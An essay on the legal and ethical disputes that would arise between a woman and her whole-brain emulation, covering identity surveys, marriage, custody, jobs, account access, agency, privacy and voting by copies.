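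The preference for the original became weaker when participants took the copy's point of view. Some read a description in which they wake as the copy, feel as if they have switched bodies, and look back at their old living body but no longer feel that they are there. Across the versions with a living and a dead original, this raised the share choosing the copy from 6% to 33%, and the share choosing both from 13% to 25%. The wording is rather leading, but Ana's emulation would probably describe her first afternoon in much the same way.

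Killing the original made less difference, raising the share choosing the copy from 15% to 24% across both points of view. When the original died and participants read no description of the copy's experience, only 11% chose the copy. So most people in that version did not think they had survived as the copy, even though there was no living original with a competing claim.

In the scenario for a further experiment, scientists killed the original, woke the copy and then revived the original. The share of participants choosing the copy fell from 32% to 16% after the revival. Of those who had first chosen the copy, 34% stayed with it, 23% switched to the original and 41% switched to both. Some participants therefore changed their answer when the original returned, as Nozick's theory predicts, but the largest group switched to both, which his theory rules out.

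De Freitas and Rips think answers of "both" do not reflect how people really represent identity. As evidence, they offer two further experiments with stories in which the original disappears. In one, 62% of participants said both of Derek's successors were Derek, and 57% of another group said both could get into bed with his wife. The difference was statistically significant, but it seems too small to show that people take their answers back when something important is at stake.

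In the other experiment, participants tried to imagine being in two houses at once. Only 26% reported imagining two consciousnesses. The rest imagined a single consciousness that, for example, flipped between the houses or watched a split screen. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that one mind would look out through two pairs of eyes, but defenders of branching do not need to think that. On Wiley's account, each successor has her own stream of experience and remembers being the same earlier person.

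### Toys and hamsters

A preference for originals over matching duplicates appears early in life. *Cognitive Metaphysics* describes an experiment in which children aged three to six brought a favourite toy to a laboratory with a "duplication machine". After the machine had apparently copied the toy, most wanted the one they thought was theirs. Some would not let their toy go into the machine.

Children also doubt that duplicating a living thing copies everything about it. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster that a machine had apparently duplicated. The children thought that the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than its memories of events. Woike and colleagues report that children were even less likely to expect the original's memories in the copy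 when the researchers gave the original a name.

Adults may have a similar doubt. Participants in *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions* judged that duplicating a person's body was less likely to preserve the person's thoughts than their emotions and actions. Some people in De Freitas and Rips's study may therefore have chosen the original because they did not fully believe that the copy had their minds, despite the story. Ana's emulation has her memories, by assumption. To the extent that the preference for originals comes from this doubt, it should not count against the emulation.

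### Philosophers and people who preserve brains

Specialists are also divided. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* cites the PhilPapers survey of philosophers on a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a replica elsewhere. Of the respondents, 40.1% considered this death, 35.2% considered it survival, 10.1% were undecided, and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter. The question is about a replica with a living body, so the figures do not show how many philosophers would expect to survive as a computer program.

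The same work asked 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains whether an ideal emulation would be genuine revival. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) leaned towards no or rejected the idea, and one was unsure. The group is small, and its members have more reason than most to hope that emulation works. They were also thinking of someone who would otherwise stay dead. A person can believe that an emulation would revive her after death without thinking that it should get half her house while she is alive.

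One respondent said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn that it was running on a computer. If so, a court that asks the emulation whether she is Ana would learn little beyond what Ana thought about emulation before the scan.

### What opinion can settle

Opinion is most useful for choosing a default rule. When someone dies without a will, the law can reasonably aim to do what most people in that position would have wanted. A legislature could do the same for people who are scanned without leaving instructions, and anyone who disagreed with the default could sign different terms. Woike and colleagues' first study is the closest evidence, because participants divided the money before the split, as pre-scan Ana would. It makes equal shares a plausible starting point, but people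 might choose differently if they expected to go home afterwards and keep living in the house.

Such a survey would also have to ask about different goods separately, because a poll about debts would be a poor guide to opinion about possessions. In another of Protzko and colleagues' studies, 1,500 American adults read a story in which surgeons swapped two people's brains. Among those who understood the story, 35% assigned the whole fine to the mind that had incurred it and 26% to the body. When asked who could drive the car, only 25% sided fully with the mind and 13% with the body.

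On Nozick's theory, opinion could do more than guide a legislature, because each person's own view of what matters helps determine who she will be. But Ana's identity would depend on her own view, not the majority's. If 87% of Americans would identify with their originals and Ana would not, Nozick's theory gives a court no reason to overrule her about who she is.

There are also reasons to distrust the answers. Bernard Williams showed in 1970 that the same events can seem to move a person into a new body or leave her where she was, depending on how someone describes them. Woike and colleagues note that later experiments confirmed this. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* accepts that we have at least some reason to distrust such judgments if they come from cognitive biases. The problem may not affect every case, since Protzko and colleagues found no consistent difference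 between calling an operation a brain swap and calling it a body swap.

Even a stable majority would not make a rule just. For centuries many people accepted that a wife's property should belong to her husband, but their agreement did not make this fair to wives. The surveys about copying have a similar bias, because everyone who answered them was an original. When the researchers helped participants imagine waking as the copy, many more sided with the copy. A court that relied on the 87% figure would be relying on people who had mostly considered the dispute from the original's side.

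A better experiment would give both candidates all of the participant's memories, keep the original alive, and ask participants how to divide the property instead of asking them to judge identity. Half the participants would read the story as the original and half as the emulation. If both groups chose similar shares, neither claimant could easily dismiss the result as the other side's opinion.

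## Marriage, children, jobs, accounts and votes

Besides a house and savings, Ana had a spouse, a child, a job, a passport and a vote. A judge can't divide these between the two Anas by percentage, or order them sold and split the proceeds. Most of them also involve someone else, such as an employer, who may have a strong preference about which Ana to deal with.

### Luis and the two wives

Suppose Ana is married to Luis. On the evening of the scan, the original is at home and the emulation has messaged him. Neither Ana has a right to his love. He was free to leave Ana before the scan and still is, so he may stay with the original, choose the emulation or leave both. If all three agree, he may stay with both.

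Legal marriage is less flexible. Ulrich writes in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy* that a copied person's spouse could be married only to the original, if identity requires an unbroken path through space, or to all the copies, if it requires only the information in the brain. Ulrich also asks which copies would be married to each other if both spouses were copied. If every version of one spouse were married to every version of the other, copying each spouse once would turn one marriage into four. A country that forbids bigamy would presumably recognise only the original's marriage, since nothing that normally ends a marriage has happened.

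Legal rules can't determine whom Luis ought to love. Blumson and Joaquin discuss this question in *Love and Fission* (2024), using the television series *Living with Yourself*. In the series, Miles pays for a therapy without knowing that it replaces him with a slightly improved clone who has his memories. The original Miles was supposed to die, but he wakes up in a shallow grave and goes home, where he and the clone compete for his wife, Kate. On a traditional view, love is constant, so Kate goes on loving Miles, and exclusive, so she loves nobody else. If both men are continuations of Miles, her love can't be both constant and exclusive.

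The theories of identity disagree about what constancy requires of Luis. On Nozick's theory, he should go on loving the original and has no such duty to the emulation. If Ana ceased to exist when she split, a promise to love her for as long as she lived has expired, and Luis is a widower who knows two new people with memories of being married to him. On Lewis's account, he had loved two women all along. On Parfit's view, Ana survives as both, so constancy again requires him to love both. Blumson and Joaquin think the first two results miss the spirit of constancy, which is to love someone come what may. Weakening the requirement doesn't help, because even if constancy lasted only a week, a scan partway through would leave Luis with two women to love for the rest of it.

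Blumson and Joaquin conclude that exclusivity is the more doubtful requirement, partly because Kate does seem to love both men. That is a reasonable conclusion about feelings, but the original can still object that she never agreed to share her husband. They also quote the philosopher Aaron Smuts, who says that if your lover would warmly embrace your clone, you have excellent reason to think he doesn't really love you. They answer that Smuts assumes the clone isn't you, which is what the two Anas disagree about. The philosopher Tony Milligan argues that there could be reasons to come to love a duplicate, but in his scenario the loved one has been lost, and Luis hasn't lost anyone.

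If Luis wants the emulation to be his legal wife, he may face an objection that Cheong (2026) raises against marrying AI companions in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* On this view, marriage is more than a private agreement because it joins families, creates networks of mutual obligation and makes each partner vulnerable to the other. The emulation fits this description much better than a companion program does, because she remembers years of obligations to Luis's parents and he can hurt her as badly as he can hurt the original. Cheong's alternative may be more useful to her. The Berkman Klein Center's *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) summarises it as legal protection for particular needs, such as privacy, caregiving and medical decisions, without extending marriage. Luis could then stay married to the original and still name the emulation as someone the hospital should consult.

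If Luis leaves the original, she has the ordinary claims of a divorcing wife. If he stays with her, the emulation has in effect been divorced in one afternoon without a hearing. He owes the emulation an honest answer, and probably more patience than he would owe a stranger. It is harder to see why he should owe her money, especially if Ana never told him about the scan. Whoever made the emulation should compensate her for the loss of her marriage.

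Friends have an easier time because friendship isn't exclusive. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) imagines that his friends and relatives might not know that his replica had replaced him. Ana's friends will know, since the emulation can't meet them in person, but they can stay friends with both women. Their main difficulty is that if they told Ana a secret last year, two people could now repeat it.

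### Ana's son

Suppose the child is a six-year-old boy called Leo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* separates legal, social and biological parenthood from moral parenthood, which means having the moral rights and responsibilities of a parent. The original is Leo's biological and legal mother. The emulation has no genes, but she remembers getting up at night to feed him and cares about him as much as the original does.

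An emulation who wanted a quiet life might try to refuse any contact with Leo. Parfit's 1987 essay describes a replica called Backup, whom a judge sentences for a crime that Parfit committed before the copying. Backup protests that he didn't choose to resemble Parfit or to have these apparent memories, and the emulation could make the same protest about being responsible for Leo. The protest is a good one if she is a new person, but if she is a continuation of Ana, she has Ana's duties too, even though the original can also look after him. In practice she is much more likely to beg to see him than to refuse.

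Luis's choice of wife doesn't settle whether the emulation may be part of Leo's life. Cutas and Hohl's *In It Together* treats marriage and parenthood as separate relationships and points out that adults who are not a child's parents can have distinct duties to the child. So a court could hold that the emulation is neither Luis's wife nor Leo's legal mother and still give her a place in Leo's life.

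Surrogacy is a real case of two claimants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the woman who carries a baby and the couple who commissioned the pregnancy sometimes both want to keep it, and that philosophers developed many recent theories of parenthood in response to such disputes. But a newborn hasn't lived with either side, whereas Leo has lived with his mother for six years, and a court that excluded the wrong woman might take away somebody he knows.

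According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, most contemporary philosophers reject the idea that children are their parents' property. Neither woman can therefore claim half of Leo on the grounds that Ana made him. A judge should decide custody based on his interests, which depend on facts about him. The emulation can read to him over a screen every evening and help with his homework, but she can't catch him when he falls off his bicycle. He might enjoy the extra attention, or a mother inside a tablet might frighten him. The judge would learn more about this from a few supervised visits than from a theory of identity.

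Time with a child is also easier to share than a house, but only among a few people. If the emulation made eight copies of herself and each of the nine wanted two hours a week with Leo, he would spend eighteen hours a week on visits. A court should refuse most of these requests because so many visits would be bad for him, even if all nine women were equally Ana.

The original might also try to make the emulation do all the childcare. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines an AI person, Shriya, who duplicates herself so that one version can work as a scientist while the other stays home with a newborn. He warns against creating a miserable homemaker who can't leave to live independently. The emulation's love for Leo would make her easy to exploit like this.

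### One job, two workers

Suppose Ana translates contracts for 4,000 a month, and on Monday she and her emulation both translate the same one. The employer hired one translator, so it should have to pay only one salary, and it owes any wages from before the scan only once. If it pays those wages into the account on file, the women can divide them as they divide the savings. But if the employer knowingly uses translations from both women after the scan, it should pay both. The original can't collect the emulation's wages, because Bostrom and Shulman seem right that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it, and the same surely holds for an emulation.

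It is less clear which of them may keep the job. People who promise personal service usually can't send a substitute without the employer's agreement. An opera house that hired a soprano, for example, doesn't have to accept her sister instead. The emulation is a substitute if only the original is Ana, but not if both are. Many employers could ignore this question and consider what they hired Ana to do. A translation agency gets the same skill from either woman, while a hospital may need a nurse with hands. Where either could do the job, the original has the better claim to keep it, because she has done nothing to lose it. The employer can offer the emulation a second contract if there is enough work.

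This problem would rarely arise in the society of emulations that Hanson describes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation*, an emulation there makes a new copy for each job it gets, so every copy has a job waiting. Ana's emulation, by contrast, woke up remembering a job that someone else was already doing.

Other personal promises follow a similar pattern. If Ana promised to speak at a friend's wedding, the friend can choose which woman speaks, and one speech keeps the promise. Promises not to do something are different. Suppose Ana promised her employer never to reveal a client's secrets. The original's silence doesn't protect the client if the emulation talks. If the emulation were free to talk because she was a new person, anyone could get around a confidentiality agreement by being scanned. The law should therefore hold both women to this promise, whatever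 it decides about the wedding.

### Passwords, fingerprints and passports

Each woman will need to prove to a bank or a border official that she is Ana. Institutions usually check what a person knows, what she has, or what her body is like. Each check gives one of the two women an advantage, though its designers were only trying to keep out impostors.

| Check | Original | Emulation | View it favours by default |
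|---|---|---|---|
| Password or security question | Passes | Passes | Both continue Ana equally, or Relation R matters |
| Code sent to Ana's phone | Has the phone | Fails without it | None in principle, but the original in practice |
| Fingerprint or face | Passes | Fails without a body | Only the same organism is Ana |
| Passport | Matches the photograph | Cannot match it in person | One holder, normally the original |
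| Questions from an old friend | Passes | Passes | Both continue Ana equally, or Relation R matters |

Passwords work because normally only one person knows them. After the scan, both the original and the emulation know Ana's password. If her bank relies on the password alone, whichever of them logs in first can change it and shut the other out. The emulation could do this within minutes of waking up, perhaps faster if the laboratory runs her above human speed. If the bank also sends a code to Ana's phone, the original gets access because she has the phone. Logging in first or having the phone is a poor basis for deciding who owns 100,000 in savings.

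Fingerprints and faces are harder to share, but checking them doesn't settle who owns an account. An identical twin may be able to unlock her sister's phone with her face, but that doesn't make the phone hers. The original would still own her savings if she burned her fingertips and could no longer pass a fingerprint scan. The emulation fails the scan because she has no fingers, which doesn't settle whether she has a claim to the savings.

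A passport also names only one holder. The emulation may not need to cross a border in person, but banks often ask for a passport before they open an account. If she must use Ana's passport, she depends on the original to lend it to her before she can earn and save. The government could give her separate identity papers that record when she started running and whose scan she came from. These would let her act for herself without admitting that she isn't Ana. Meanwhile, banks should freeze large payments and give the two women different passwords as soon as they learn of the scan.

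### Acting on Ana's behalf

The women might also cooperate, with the emulation handling Ana's affairs while the original sleeps. In *The Use of "Uploaded Mind" Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, Kauppi (2021) asks whether Finnish law would allow a person to enter into contracts through an emulation of her own mind, without doing anything herself at the time.

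Kauppi thinks an emulation could generally perform legal acts, because people are free to contract in any way the law doesn't rule out. The exceptions are acts that require a physical document, a handwritten signature or witnesses. A Finnish will needs a signature and two witnesses over 15 who are present together, and a prenuptial agreement needs a signature on paper, so an emulation couldn't make either. But Finnish law lets patients state their wishes about treatment orally, so Kauppi thinks an emulation could state them for someone in a coma. Kauppi also finds nothing to stop it from expressing a comatose person's willingness to marry, though both partners must be present at the wedding. A Finnish court seems very unlikely to accept this.

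Kauppi argues that the emulation is a tool rather than a legal agent, because only a person can represent another person. It is more like a vending machine, which sells drinks on terms that its owner set earlier. The emulation's owner therefore bears the cost of its mistakes. In one of Kauppi's examples, the emulation has the same values as the user but no longer has the same information. It sees that the rent is due and takes out an expensive loan to pay it, not knowing that the user has agreed to renovate the landlord's summer cottage instead.

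Kauppi would reduce this risk by scanning people again when they change their minds, and would not let the emulation learn for itself. If Ana's emulation is conscious, that would be a horrible life for her. Kauppi holds that even a conscious emulation should have no rights, because it was never alive. This conflicts with the assumption that Ana's emulation matters morally as much as anyone else, and Kauppi gives no good reason why a mind's history should make its suffering irrelevant.

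If the law counts the emulation as a person, the original could make her an agent under ordinary agency law by signing a power of attorney that limits what she may do and for how long. The emulation would be liable if she exceeded those limits. The original should keep the authority narrow while they are still arguing about the house. The emulation should be careful too, because signing "on behalf of Ana" suggests that she is not Ana herself.

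### Keeping secrets from each other

The two women know each other's medical history, old love affairs and private opinion of Luis's mother. Neither can forget these things on request, but a court could forbid each from publishing what would harm the other, and apply the usual privacy rules to anything that happened after the scan.

It is harder to stop the two women from predicting each other. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI able to build a detailed model of someone's inner thoughts might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking. The emulation began as a detailed model of the original, so she doesn't have to build one. If she wants to know the lowest offer the original would accept for her share of the house, she can ask herself what she would accept. The original can predict the emulation in the same way. No judge could ban this, but their lawyers could exchange sealed offers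 through a third person, so that neither woman gained much by guessing.

Sandberg told Live Science that copies would be obvious witnesses at trials because of their privileged information about each other. Suppose the police suspect that Ana robbed a bank before the scan. If the emulation is a new person, a court might compel her to describe the robbery, and a suspect's right to silence would protect her little once somebody had scanned her. If both women are Ana, making the emulation testify looks like making Ana incriminate herself. The safer rule is to let both stay silent about events before the scan, whichever view of identity is correct. The rule need not cover what the original did afterwards, since the emulation knows about that only as any other witness would.

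Treating both as Ana risks letting one coerce the other. Jeff Sebo observes in *The Just Soul* (2014) that most philosophers would let a person's day self coerce her night self in ways they would not let her coerce somebody else. On that reasoning, the original might lock the emulation out of Ana's accounts for the emulation's own good, much as a smoker might hide her own cigarettes. But Sebo argues that parties who share psychological continuity can still owe each other compromise. The case for compromise is even stronger for the two Anas, because both are awake at once and either can object.

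### Copies at the ballot box

The disputes so far mostly concern people who knew Ana, but copying her affects everyone when it comes to votes and public benefits. When Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) appeared, he pointed out in Live Science that if copying were cheap, people could stuff ballot boxes with copies of themselves. He also asked whether inactive backups would have shares in the original's property.

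Idle backups seem the easier case. A stored scan of Ana can't read a ballot, spend money or go hungry, so it should get no vote or benefit until somebody runs it. It differs from a coma patient, who keeps her rights, because the patient is a living person with a family and nobody can duplicate her by buying more hard drives. Ana may still have good reason to stop people from deleting or stealing the file.

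Running copies could swing an election at very little cost. Kauppi gives the example of a woman whose six copies let her cast seven votes. Suppose a candidate in a small town is 200 votes behind, and an emulation costs 10,000 a year to run. Running 201 emulations for one day would cost about 5,500. If they were copies of the candidate, they would vote for the candidate without being told to.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that familiar principles would soon conflict:

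1. Digital minds could multiply far faster than human beings.
2. If each has an equal vote, they could form a huge majority and control taxes, benefits and property law.
3. If each has an equal claim to a basic income, the money would run out, or the payments would fall below what a human needs to live.
4. So society must either treat digital minds unequally or restrict copying.

If 1,000,000 a year is split equally among 100 people, each gets 10,000. If each of them makes nine emulations, which also get equal shares, the payment falls to 1,000. Humans might be even worse off if the money were divided according to how much good it does. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to become cheap to run, so the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. On voting, their later work offers a choice between changing the rule of one person, one vote and regulating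 the creation of minds that reliably support a cause.

Dearnaley's forum post *3. Uploading* would give each original biological person one vote, which any copies must split or assign among themselves. The two Anas would have half a vote each, and making more copies would gain them nothing, as with shares of property by branch. This rule is simple and hard to cheat. But Dearnaley also applies it to human rights and moral worth, where it makes little sense because nobody can have half a right not to be killed. Even for votes the rule is open to question, because identical twins also began as one embryo and each gets a full vote.

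The obvious objection to any such rule is that it gives a copy less of a vote because of how she came to exist, even though the non-discrimination principles imply that she has the same moral status as the original. Shulman and Bostrom say themselves that differences from human minds can't justify such a rule for whole brain emulations. They suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for human beings with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, society would surely limit how many they made. Parents might have to set aside enough money in advance to support each child, or get a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their voting power with their duplicates.

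This test shows that such limits need not come from prejudice against digital minds, but not that they are all equally fair. A deposit or a quota restricts someone who wants to make a copy, before the copy exists, whereas splitting the vote restricts the copy, who may have had no say. If Ana chose the scan, a defender of branching can answer that the emulation chose it too. But if a thief ran it, both women lose half a vote because of a crime against them.

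It therefore seems better to restrict copying and give a lawfully made emulation a full vote. One extra voter makes almost no difference to a national election. But the restriction would have to be tight. Schwitzgebel points out that if each AI person could divide once a year, the population could still double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten years. He suggests that requiring humanlike costs and delays might work, though AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive.

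Legislatures would also need a rule for illegal copies. Schwitzgebel mentions a seven-year waiting period before voting, like the one many immigrants face, but warns that it might only postpone the chaos by a few elections. It would at least make cheating expensive, since running the candidate's 201 emulations for seven years would cost about 14 million, provided that time spent switched off didn't count toward the wait. By then the emulations might also have changed enough to vote for somebody else. The wait would still be unfair to a copy who had no part in the fraud, but it would end, whereas half a vote might be permanent.

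The emulation can't wait seven years for benefits if she will stop running next month. Her maker should pay first, from a deposit if there was one, and the state should cover her basic running costs if the maker has disappeared. The state could send the money directly to the company that runs her server, so that a thief who made a hundred copies of Ana couldn't collect a hundred incomes.
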